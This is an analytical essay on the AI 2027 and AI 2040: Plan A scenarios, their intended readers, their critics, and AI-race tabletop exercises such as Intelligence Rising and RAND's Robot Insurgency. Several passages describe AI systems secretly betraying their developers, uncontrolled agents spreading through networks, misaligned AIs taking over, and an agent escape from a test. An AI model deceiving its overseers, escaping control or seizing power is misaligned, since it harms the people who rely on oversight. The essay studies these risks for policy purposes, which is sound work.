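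If Kokotajlo's account is right, *AI 2027* is a story for the public in which a few powerful people make nearly all the decisions, which counts against the hypothesis that a scenario's audience shapes its cast. His account is second-hand, and the authors consulted people in Washington before publication. They also promoted the finished scenario on podcasts, including those of Dwarkesh Patel and Ross Douthat, where an official might hear of it as easily as anyone else. But asking for comments can help authors find errors as well as win over staffers, and there is little evidence here that they targeted officials when distributing the scenario, which would contradict what Kokotajlo told Huang.

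He revealed more of his theory of change when Sun asked whether such scenarios can become self-fulfilling. He said he would feel silly telling everyone that they were heading for a cliff while asking them not to mention it in case the driver sped up. He concluded that "our best hope is getting the bus driver to slam the brakes".

In Kokotajlo's image of a bus, the warning is for everyone on board, but only the driver can brake. He had just been discussing companies that might use his work as an excuse to go faster, so the driver probably stands for the people who run those companies, perhaps together with the officials who could stop them. The passengers have to understand the danger and protest loudly enough to influence the driver, much as the public does in the scenario. The image was improvised and is only weak evidence, but it suggests that Kokotajlo gives power to a few people even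 when he is thinking about a wide audience.

### What Vance took from it

Vance had read the scenario but hadn't listened to Douthat's podcast with Kokotajlo. In a May 2025 interview, Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. According to the *New York Times* transcript, Vance replied, "I don't know. That's a good question." He wondered whether China would pause too, and whether Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if it didn't.

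In AI 2027, the less worried researchers and executives make an argument like Vance's to the committee. The plot partly supports his worry, because DeepCent keeps going when OpenBrain slows down. But China's leaders in the story also want a deal. They approach American diplomats about arms control in August 2027 and get nowhere, and in December they seek a mutual slowdown. AI 2027 also suggests that a reckless Chinese programme would not produce AI that serves Beijing. Vance's answer concerns a China that controls its AI. In the slowdown ending, China's leaders only believe they control DeepCent's system, which secretly makes a deal that sacrifices their government.

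SE Gyges, a critic of the scenario, argued that readers broadly took it as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI, and cited this interview as an example. Gyges blamed the thriller plot and the rewriting for entertainment, and noted that only American AI turns out to be trustworthy, so making AI safe and making America win become the same project. The slowdown ending partly supports this criticism. In it, the president shuts down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which then defeats its foreign rival. That ending could please a hawkish official or the head of a leading company.

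However, the evidence for "broadly" is thin. It is mainly one reader's answer to a question in which Douthat himself brought up the arms race. After reading AI 2027, Huang and Dai talked about helplessness and concentrated power and showed little interest in beating China. A reader who takes the race as the lesson also has to ignore the ending in which racing kills almost everyone.

It is also hard to tell how much the scenario influenced Vance. GZERO Media had earlier described him as favouring less regulation of AI and claiming that technology companies talked about existential risk to win friendlier rules. His later admission that he didn't know whether the government could pause was a markedly different position, but he could have reached it for many reasons. Competition with China, for example, was a familiar theme in Washington long before April 2025.

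The scenario seems to have had little effect on Vance's views about employment. Asked about people becoming obsolete, he said that there were more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived. Matthew Yglesias objected in *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, published in Slow Boring, that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. Yglesias read Vance's answers as a pitch to technology executives who fear regulation, but gave him credit for engaging with the subject at all.

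Vance could recognise himself in AI 2027 because its vice president wins the 2028 election, and Kokotajlo has confirmed to jasmi.news that the team had Vance in mind. They had asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and made their best guess. A sitting vice president is an obvious guess, so his victory isn't evidence of flattery. The character campaigns, gives speeches and defends the committee, but AI 2027 never shows him casting a vote on it. Vance didn't claim a decisive role in the interview either. He doubted whether the government could pause and, as Catholic News Agency (2025) reported, looked forward to moral guidance on AI from Pope Leo.

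### Hidden choices

Huang mainly objects that the scenario presents the future as something that happens to people. The authors advertise their forecasting record and surround the plot with charts and research, which she thinks makes the events seem almost inevitable to anyone new to the subject. The authors say in a footnote that they hope the story won't come true, but they don't mark the points where someone could intervene. Huang works on AI herself and could not see where her decisions came in. A friend of hers in AI safety found the scenario depressing.

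Huang and Dai also object to the vote. Huang calls it a "very 'neat' understanding of power" for two committee members to decide whether humanity dies or spreads across the galaxy. She thinks the authors underrate coordination, and she points to their own description of the slowdown ending, which depends partly on luck and on virtuous people winning power struggles. The scenario also treats the use of AI in the economy as something that simply happens, although people decide whether to buy it and whom to replace.

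According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the team would publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, because these would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. Huang asked why they hadn't waited and released everything together. The recommendations came in July 2026, fifteen months after the scenario, and until then the group had given readers only scattered hints of its advice. Axios reported that the recommendations would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, whereas Larsen feared it might otherwise take a single year.

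Huang and Dai are right that the scenario conceals choices, but readers can find them in the text. The president rejects nationalisation, American diplomats ignore China's approach, British officials accept a loose definition, and voters reject control by Congress. The story could have branched at any of these points. Dai acknowledges that *AI 2027* contains "hidden decision points", and would have liked an interactive version that let readers follow different actions to different results.

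Their wish for an empowering forecast is harder to grant. If the authors believe that protesters would fail, showing them win would make the forecast more encouraging but less honest. With more branches, the authors could show what follows from a successful protest while saying that they don't expect one. Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He told Sun that the team was working on two more branches, and that a tree of scenarios would also stop readers from taking a single story as certain.

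The complaint about adoption points to a gap in the cast, since managers across the economy could refuse to replace their staff and no group of them does. But this gap has little effect on the central decision, because Agent-4 speeds up research inside OpenBrain, and an insurance company could not prevent that by keeping its clerks. AI 2027 may use the six-to-four vote to show that the decision could go either way. A committee vote is still a very tidy way to settle it, and a real president might override the committee or never convene it.

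### Forecasts that bring themselves about

Huang and Dai also argue that nobody can forecast the future of AI from outside, because a famous forecast changes what people do. Huang compares this to venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts the money that then makes it win. Dai mentions the claim that confident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 persuaded some supporters to stay home, though she admits that this after-the-fact explanation is hard to check.

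Kokotajlo told Huang that he did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect the scenario to influence events that much. She thought he underrated himself, and she was right about its reach, since Vice President Vance had read it within seven weeks of publication. Vance's interview doesn't show whether it changed any decision.

With Sun, Kokotajlo distinguished two ways in which the prophecy could fulfil itself. One is that AI systems might learn from stories about takeover in their training data and act them out. Kokotajlo thinks a company should remove such stories, but that an AI that would seize power because it had read one is unsafe even if they are removed. He compares it to a moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. The engineers should take the raccoons out, but the astronauts still shouldn't get on. This is a good argument against trusting such an AI, but it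 doesn't show that the stories are harmless, since a company in a hurry may deploy the AI anyway.

He takes the other route more seriously, and says it keeps him up at night a bit. AI companies might use the scenario in their pitches to investors, raise more money and go faster. They might also cite the Chinese threat, or a careless competitor, as a reason to cut corners on safety. He argues that they would find some other justification if *AI 2027* didn't exist, and that the benefit of warning the public far outweighs the harm.

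The two parts of that defence are in tension. If companies do what they want regardless of what anyone writes, it is hard to see how a scenario could get them to slow down. If a scenario can slow them down, it can presumably speed them up too. Kokotajlo could answer that the scenario will change more minds among the public than at the companies, because the companies already expect something like *AI 2027*, as he says many of their employees do, while the public does not. That answer is coherent, but it depends on how much each group learned from the scenario and what it then did. He offers no evidence on either point, and his critics have not documented a company that used the scenario to raise money.

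Some parts of the story are also more likely than others to be self-fulfilling. No reader will try to bring about the ending in which humanity dies, because nobody wants it. But a company head might well want a government contract and his competitors' computing power, and a defence official might want a crash programme against China. Readers with the means to act can pursue those parts of the story and ignore the warning. The risk is therefore greatest with these readers, whom Kokotajlo told Huang he was not mainly trying to reach.

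## Tabletop exercises in which officials and executives play the parts

Policy researchers call war games like those behind *AI 2027* tabletop exercises, because the players usually sit round a table and talk through an imagined crisis. The people an exercise is meant to persuade also play its characters. Every participant needs a part with real choices, because a player with nothing to decide will soon lose interest, whereas someone can read a whole scenario in which nobody like her appears.

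### How a game runs

Intelligence Rising grew out of an unstructured role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. The version that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* has four teams, which play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years and runs roughly like this:

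1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among projects on a chart of future AI technologies. No team knows what the others have chosen.
3. A team can keep its policy actions or its research secret, in which case the facilitator resolves them in private.
4. The facilitator decides what happens and tells the story of the turn, using each team's budget, its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and often dice.

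Suppose the Tencent team is secretly building the most advanced AI on the chart, and the US government and Microsoft launch a joint cyberattack to steal it. The facilitator weighs the two sides' cyber power and rolls dice. If the attack succeeds, Tencent's players may not find out until the last turn. Because players are limited to two actions, a president who uses both on getting re-elected has none left for AI.

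The game usually ends when a team reaches the top of the chart by developing AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

A debrief normally follows the exercise. In those run by RAND, an American policy research organisation, the facilitator asks players to reassess their first decisions in light of what happened later. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done to prevent it.

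### What happened in 43 games

Three facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI. The others were for existing groups, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, six student groups, four AI companies and two insurers. This breakdown has no separate category for government departments. So students and charity workers often played presidents, which counts against the idea that the designers chose an elite cast to match the players.

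Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the same events recurred across games. Teams secretly stole one another's research while publicly condemning it. The players of the Chinese government and the Chinese company tended to sit together and plan as one team, though nobody had told them to. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader, and in a few, somebody used nuclear weapons. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated.

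No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some players agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had built such a system, and those games often went better. Without a pause, several teams often finished building one on the same turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one failure meant a bad ending for everyone. If each system had a 70 percent chance of being safe (an invented figure), three systems would all be safe about a third of the time.

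Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. But the designers set out to make a game about a race, gave the teams conditions for winning, and wrote the rules so that companies would outrun any government that failed to act early. The rules were therefore part of the reason governments fell behind. The players' refusal to delay deployment is more informative, because nothing forced it and many of them cared about AI safety. But a player who wants to win the game has a reason to deploy that a frightened chief executive might not share.

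### Exercises with real officials

The players resemble their parts most closely in some of RAND's sessions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, starting in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and spreading through computer systems worldwide.

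All the players advise the same president, so they argue about what to recommend rather than plot against one another, as players do in Intelligence Rising. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if an AI was acting alone, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They doubted the United States could do both, so they asked above all for a faster way to establish who was responsible.

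Of the 50 players in the four sessions, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. In one session all 11 players came from government, and in another only 1 of 12 did. The officials included former deputy secretaries, and in two of the groups senior people played posts they knew first-hand.

RAND has also used the format in Europe, with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, an invented AI model whose developer the government has funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. The funding gives the ministers some leverage over the company, so they have something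 to decide. They lose that leverage in the second turn, when a rival model appears that anyone can download.

When the officials at the table changed from American to European, the leading parts changed with them. The best test of the hypothesis is to compare what the same people write for different audiences. This comparison is similar but weaker, because these exercises are strategic scenarios, which have to include the players' decisions. The government funding for FlowGPT is more revealing. The designers may have included it because many countries have such companies, or because ministers with no influence over the developer would have had little to do. They didn't flatter the ministers, though, since the ministers lose that influence in the second turn.

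RAND's staff appear to think that groups outside government matter too. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) argues that governments alone probably can't manage the risks of advanced AI in time. Drawing on interviews, published research and five tabletop exercises, it suggests that insurers and large customers could demand safer products, and that unions could help plan for job losses. It was written for business and civil society, and Joel Predd also co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report. The absence of unions from that report's exercise is therefore weak evidence that its designers think unions have little power.

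### Who has no seat

In most of these games, people without a seat can act only through the facilitator. Intelligence Rising represents some of them as follows.

| Actor | How it enters the game |
|---|---|
| US voters | A dice roll settles an election every second turn, with allowances for the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference |
| Congress | A government that tries to nationalise a company may have to pass a check that stands for opposition in Congress |
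| Courts | The company can resist in a contest of soft power that stands for a legal challenge |
| Start-ups | They appear as sudden shocks |
| Taiwan | China may blockade the island or seize its chip factories, which slows research elsewhere |

These rules let Congress and the courts obstruct a plan but not propose one. Organised labour comes closest to having a part when unemployment causes unrest that sways an election.

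The designers tried other teams in early games and found that actors who could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it had few moves and rarely changed the outcome much. This is a reason to leave those actors out that is unrelated to the audience. But the facilitators decided what the extra teams' moves achieved. If a facilitator believes that a strike at a data centre would fail, it will fail in the game, and the designers will conclude that strikers don't matter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that other actors matter and that a larger game with more of them would probably be worthwhile.

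According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped develop the game, players originally played a wide range of powerful actors. The designers later assigned fixed roles and powers, partly to make sessions more consistent and easier to run.

A written scenario could end up with an elite cast even if no one was trying to persuade the elite. A tabletop exercise has perhaps a dozen players, and each needs something to do on every turn. A president always has a decision to make, whereas a voter acts once every few years, a judge has to wait for a case, and a striker needs thousands of others to join in. Designers who only want a playable game will therefore choose the president. The players then invent events for the characters they have, and an author who uses those events in a written scenario brings in the same characters.

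*AI 2027* fits this explanation fairly well, since the public in it applies pressure while a committee decides. The committee has ten votes, which is about the size of a tabletop group, but there is no evidence that it came from a game.

AI Futures Project's own exercise also shows that designers can give roles to more groups. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a session as the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. It starts in January 2028 with an AI that can do the work of a company's best engineers. The roles are the US government, China, an AI company's leaders, its safety team, the AIs, and a shared role for the press and public. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, including unions, courts and smaller states, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months.

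### Whether playing changes anyone's mind

The evidence that these games change what players believe is weak. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they have seen that players' views can shift a lot. Players became more willing to discuss drastic change from AI and less sure of their own forecasts. During a game, their attention also moved from privacy and disinformation to catastrophe.

The three people who reported these changes designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and had no comparison group. A player who talks about catastrophe when the chart of technologies has reached its most dangerous level may go back to worrying about privacy the next day. They present the changes as impressions and say that a separate study with surveys and interviews is under way.

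The facilitators are more specific about how their own views changed. They became more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in that race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They had far more exposure to the game than any player, but they also lived through four years of rapid progress in AI, so the game may not explain all of the change.

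RAND has run its exercises often enough to collect better evidence of whether they affect decisions. Rich Girven, one of the people behind the series, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. He describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", so the note-takers record which plans and powers the players wish they had. Those notes can help a government decide what to prepare. But to show that playing affects decisions, someone would have to track what officials decide once they return to their departments and compare it with what colleagues who hadn't played decide.

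### Discoveries and forecasts

The best defence of games is that players think of things authors miss. Kokotajlo's favourite example is an AI-built lie detector, which he described to jasmi.news as "something that we just weren't thinking about" before it came up in a game. The detector made a treaty more credible because anyone who wanted to cheat would have had to hide it from the chain of command.

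A lone author can also surprise himself, as Kokotajlo did when he worked out why lagging companies might start to favour regulation. But a game adds opponents, who will look for uses of an invention its inventor never intended. Within a single game, players used the device first to check treaties and then to purge disloyal staff.

Kokotajlo's team allowed the lie detector because it seemed that AIs somewhat smarter than people and thinking 50 times as fast could probably build one. That is a judgement about plausibility, not evidence that anyone could build one. The lie detector also gives a new tool to the same cast, since presidents and their staff take the test and read the results. A game that included a union might have produced a different kind of surprise.

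Players' choices are also not forecasts of what real leaders would do. RAND tells its players to represent the interests of their office, but not to imitate anyone who has held it. In Intelligence Rising, even American players had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one. The players, mostly from Europe and North America, portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, which may reflect their own outlook more than Beijing's. In the Taiwan war game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), Americans played the Chinese side, and the report warns that they may have assumed that Chinese leaders think as Americans do.

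Experienced officials can reduce this problem when they play their own government. A former deputy secretary knows which options her department would offer a president. But she still has only two hours, her career isn't at stake, and recommending a shutdown of the power grid doesn't cut off anyone's electricity.

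## AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario that recommends choices to the US government

Kokotajlo's team has now run about 100 tabletop exercises. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, he said that the United States and China quite often agree in these games to shut down AI, but usually too late. Earlier that month, his team at the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the two governments act in time. Larsen led the work, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others wrote the scenario with him. They call it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", which makes it a prescriptive scenario.

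### The choice in 2029

The story starts in the present, and little changes at first. AI agents take on more work, and Congress passes a transparency act that does not change the race between companies. By 2028 the companies spend more on data centres than the United States spends on its armed forces, and AI dominates the presidential election. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the authors leave open who wins, but the winner carries out the policy they campaigned on. When the new president takes office in 2029, the companies are about a year from automating their own research.

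At this point *AI 2040* sets out five plans. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy's guide for executives written partly with AI, relays the estimates from the scenario's supplements. The odds that each plan happens are shown as the range of five authors' estimates. The last column gives Lifland's estimates, which assume that somebody attempts the plan from early 2029.

| Plan | What the United States does | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
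|---|---|---|---|
| D, race | Lets companies automate AI research at close to full speed | 25–50% | 25% |
| C, burn the lead | Slows down by a few months, but stays ahead of China | 10–20% if a company acts alone, 8–25% with regulation | 40–45% |
| B, fight China | Slows down and sabotages Chinese AI to keep its lead | 8–15% | 50% |
| A, verified slowdown | Agrees with China to develop AI slowly and in public | 3–15% | 72% |
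| S, shut it all down | Agrees with other countries to halt frontier AI for years | No separate estimate | No estimate |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A beats B, C and D. The authors are more sympathetic to Plan S and think it might even be better than Plan A. They prefer Plan A because they expect Plan S's shutdown to collapse within a decade or so. The race would then resume with less safety research done, since researchers would have had no better systems to study.

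In the main story the president chooses Plan A and China accepts. Each country declares its AI chips and sends inspectors to the other's data centres, and both stop training new models for about six months while people keep using existing ones. Most other countries join within the year, in a body called the Consortium. Research resumes in 2030 in data centres that publish nearly everything they do except the model weights, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, governments pause development again. They spend the following years on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2040 they allow a cautious advance to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived around 2030.

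Even with the slowdown, the US economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, and countries later agree to limit their growth to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a dividend that the government pays from fees on computing power and robots.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

A deal of this kind creates a new danger if it fails. The world keeps building data centres throughout the 2030s, so a second race would start with much more computing power than the first. Kokotajlo guessed on Lawfare that AI research would go about three times as fast with ten times the computing power, and ten times as fast with a hundred times. At that tenfold speed, a last stretch to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 could take five weeks.

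The remedy in "AI 2040: Plan A" is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States and China both hold kill switches for them. In case somebody has tampered with the switches, each country also builds data centres where the other could easily seize them, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, Chinese forces would move on the data centres in Mongolia, and the Americans would wreck their own machines to keep them out of Chinese hands. The same would happen in Canada with the roles reversed. Data centres older than the deal would survive, leaving both countries with roughly the computing power they had in 2029.

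Kokotajlo claims only that Plan A would be riskier without this arrangement, not that it needs it. He thinks frightened governments might otherwise fire missiles at data centres in each other's territory, which could start a world war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, also relies on the threat of sabotage, but each state has to find its own way to attack. In Plan A, the two sides agree on the means of destruction beforehand.

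The threat may become less believable as the deal succeeds. According to Hamamoto, AIs and robots do about 85 percent of all work by value in 2035, so a president who pressed the switch would wreck the US economy as well as China's. Kokotajlo sees the growing damage a breakdown would do as a reason for both countries to keep the deal. That should discourage an open breach, but a government could still cheat a little, betting that nobody would destroy most of the world's production over a minor violation.

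### What the authors assume and what they forecast

*AI 2040* is a conditional forecast told as a story. It assumes that the US government adopts its plan and forecasts what follows, including how other countries react. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "assumes the government does what we recommend". Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections but isn't an author this time, put it more strongly in *Introducing Plan A*, writing that America "makes only good choices" while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have reason to.

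AI 2040: Plan A uses a method called scenario scrutiny. Someone who favours a policy tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, and looks for where the story stops being believable. AI Futures Project thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test. The group says few people attempt it because it exposes the flaws in their own favourite policies, and doing it for a rival's policy takes a lot of work for little gain.

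A tabletop exercise is a harder test of the plan, because some players will try to break it. In about ten of the team's games, the United States and China started with an informal agreement on something like Plan A, and these games went much better on average than the others. But in roughly two of them, governments limited computing power without making research public. Few people could work with the AIs, so safety research hardly advanced. After a couple of years a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. This result supports the plan's openness requirement, although two games is a very small sample and Kokotajlo already held this view. During drafting, he had argued for total transparency against colleagues who thought ordinary audits would probably be enough.

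The scenario scrutiny in *AI 2040* is weakest on what looks like the hardest step, getting a president to adopt the plan. *AI 2040* describes how public debate might bring that about but treats this as unlikely. 80,000 Hours reports the authors' probability for Plan A or something like it as 5 to 20 percent, a little above the range in the supplement, perhaps because it includes similar plans. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare in August, noted that Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent and cut the chance of Plan D from 30 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo made these changes after AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

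The main story depicts a future that its authors consider unlikely. Lifland puts the chance of a "great future" at 42 percent if someone attempts Plan A. Multiplying that by a 5 to 20 percent chance of adoption gives roughly a 2 to 8 percent chance that the United States adopts the plan and things go very well. The result is only approximate because it combines estimates from different people.

The plan can still be good advice despite the low odds that it will be followed, just as a doctor can be right to tell patients to stop smoking while expecting most of them to continue. *AI 2040* is best read as a claim about what would happen if the plan were followed, and readers can challenge each step of that claim. The claim covers the plan as a whole, and the games with limits but no openness suggest that adopting only half of it might bring less than half the benefit.

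The plan's success also depends on what kind of government adopts it. A president who understood the dangers and chose Plan A early would probably appoint capable regulators, but one who adopted it in a panic might not. If the plan fails, Kokotajlo thinks the most likely cause is regulators approving a dangerous AI that they wrongly believe is safe. He expects this risk to be highest in the first years of the deal, when regulators have the least experience.

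China's consent is the hardest part to classify. If the scenario assumes only American choices, its consent must be a forecast. The short stories written for Plans B, C and D give that forecast some support, since talks fail in them because the United States won't let China check American compliance, which it does allow in Plan A. But Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and think that time is on their side. As long as they believe both, he said, they will probably not want a deal. The forecast therefore depends on their changing their minds by 2029, either because of frightening incidents or because they realise that they can't catch up. The games don't settle whether they would, since those that began with Plan A assumed that China was interested in a deal.

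Even the American choices are not all recommendations. In 2032 the dividend pays every American adult $45,000, and people elsewhere get an average of $1,200. The authors would prefer to give foreigners more, and eventually the same, but they wrote what they thought an American government would do. Alexander's phrase about good choices therefore overstates how well America chooses in the story. Kokotajlo said he felt "a bit bad" that readers found it hard to tell recommendation from prediction, and that the team could have made the difference clearer if it had delayed the launch.

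### Reaching a president who may not listen

Hamamoto reports that the group's website describes Larsen as the lead author of "a scenario illustrating our recommendation to US policymakers". This description, which is outside the story itself, identifies the intended readers more clearly than anything the group had published about *AI 2027*. The authors don't expect policymakers to agree. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

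He was just as modest about the writing. When Semafor suggested that an optimistic message about prosperity might persuade people better than fear, he answered that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion. He expected to annoy a lot of people "due to clumsy framing" and hoped that "more savvy people" would turn the material into an inspiring plan. In his account, other writers would bring *AI 2040* to the public and to people in power.

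According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian news report that cites the Washington Post, he predicts that a US president will one day panic about AI. His most specific hope is that terms such as "Plan A" will already be part of public debate by then. On this theory, the authors don't need to convert the current president, only to make sure that somebody in the room knows of a worked-out option when a president wants to do something drastic.

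This fits the low odds better than ordinary lobbying does, and Kokotajlo has some reason to expect sudden changes of mind. He told 80,000 Hours that the Trump administration had gone quickly from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering a halt to a deployment of Anthropic's Claude. But his games are as much evidence against the theory as for it. Leaders in them panic and cooperate, but usually only after an AI has escaped, when a plan that takes months to put in place won't help much.

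Alexander reports a further justification for the scenario, which is that Plan A is supposed to set a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme, people can ask where the proposal leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. The scenario therefore advises the powerful and also gives ordinary readers a way to judge them.

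Some sympathetic readers doubt that the scenario suits officials. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum had "always struggled to understand who these are supposed to be for". The commenter wrote that politicians don't know or care what an acausal trade is (a bargain between parties who can't communicate), and that much of the piece is too "out there" to persuade them. One suggestion in the thread is that politicians' staffers read such work, and that it raises the authors' standing as advisers.

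Officials could plausibly hear about Plan A from staffers, since congressional staffers commented on the draft of *AI 2027*, and the authors say discussions with policymakers informed the new scenario. In September 2026 the group added a one-page summary for policymakers, which suggests it doesn't expect many of them to read a 90-page story. But no official has described learning of Plan A from staffers.

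Other readers weren't sure what kind of document Plan A was. One largely favourable review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, called the narrative "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* read it as a clear set of recommendations for the US government and asked what laws would carry them out. Someone who accepts the advice would naturally ask this, but the story offers little on legislation because its only notable act of Congress makes little difference.

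### Who acts in the plan

In Plan A, the US president makes the pivotal decision, but China's leaders can block the deal by refusing it. Once the deal is made, power passes to the regulators. Kokotajlo is frustrated by readers who think he proposes a single world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies. Because research is public, other countries can see what each one permits and can threaten, plead or bargain if they don't like it.

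Voters have a larger part than they did in *AI 2027*, where the committee votes before the 2028 election. Here the election comes before the decision, and the candidates debate the options on the scenario's flowchart. Since the winner keeps their campaign promise, voters could in principle choose between a race and a deal. But the scenario doesn't show them making that choice. It leaves the winner unspecified and branches in 2029, when the president decides.

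Companies mostly react. They race until governments stop them and then have to publish their research, which Kokotajlo expects them to dislike. Workers lose their jobs and receive the dividend, and no court or union makes a decision in Hamamoto's year-by-year outline.

Other states take part on unequal terms. The United States gets 35 percent of computing power and robots, China 20 and the rest of the world 45, but most of that last share goes to countries with nuclear weapons, data centres or chip factories. In Plan C, a group including Britain, France, India and Japan pushes hard for a deal and fails. Canada and Mongolia matter more than their place in the plot suggests, because the fail-safe depends on their consent as well as on Washington's and Beijing's. They would have to host data centres placed there so that a foreign army could seize them.

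The steps that AI 2040: Plan A recommends to readers are more modest than those in its story. They include tracking AI chips, hiring experts into government, protecting whistleblowers, and either enforcing export controls or repealing them. A single department or a few legislators could start on most of these without a treaty.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland worked on both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, so comparing them comes close to the best test of whether a scenario's readers shape its cast. In *AI 2027*, company heads share the decisive vote with officials, and American diplomats ignore China's approaches. In *AI 2040*, the president decides, company heads obey, and China becomes a partner. But *AI 2040* recommends a strategy to the US government, so the president would have a larger part even if the authors had never thought about who would read it.

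AI Futures Project also has reasons for turning to governments that have nothing to do with its audience. It doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone. If that is right, only someone with authority over all the companies can stop them, which in the United States most likely means the federal government. The case for the president in particular is weaker, since Congress could also pass a law that binds every company.

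The plan would give more people a say than the plot does. Kokotajlo asked on Lawfare how the Supreme Court could judge whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally if it didn't know how the AI was trained or what it was doing. Public research would give judges, legislators, scientists and rival companies the information they need to object. But they get it only after a US president and a Chinese leader agree to the deal, and the story includes little about how they might influence events before then.

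### The race, the dry tinder and the fairy tale

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, published a critique called *Selective optimism*. According to Kokotajlo's summary on Lawfare, Ngo argues that the group inadvertently reinforces a harmful story about a race with China, and that it would be better to deny the premise because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, Luisa Rodriguez also raised Ngo's suggestion that domestic issues might be a stronger force than the rivalry.

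Kokotajlo's reply is unusually direct evidence about the effect of an audience. He said that the group writes about the race because "that's where D.C. is at" and that "we want to sort of meet them where they are". Washington's existing concerns therefore influenced how the group framed the problem and what it emphasised, and probably how large a part China plays. The reply supports only part of the hypothesis, though. Kokotajlo didn't say that he put a president in the story to please presidents, and he does believe that the race exists.

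He conceded that Ngo may be right, and added that even someone who accepts the framing has good reason to follow the recommendations. That is a fair answer for readers who already believe in the race, but it doesn't address Ngo's worry about readers who come to believe in it, or who remember the rivalry but forget the way out of it. Vance's answer to Douthat about a pause may be an example of this.

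Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought criticised the plan's mechanics in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. As Frazier described the argument on Lawfare, if companies around the world build data centres throughout the slowdown, the added computing power means that whoever breaks the deal can set off a much faster race than the one the deal prevented. On this view, a slowdown that doesn't last could leave the world worse off than no deal.

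AI 2040: Plan A proposes destroying compute if the deal collapses, and Kokotajlo agrees with the reasoning behind this. He thinks a collapse after some years would be at least no worse than never having had a deal, since people would understand AI better and the extra machines would be gone. This depends on the destruction working and on what researchers have published in the meantime, because known algorithms can't be destroyed. The scenario tries to limit this problem by having its Consortium steer progress towards bigger data centres and away from cleverer methods. Several years of open research would surely improve the methods anyway, and those improvements would remain after the machines were destroyed.

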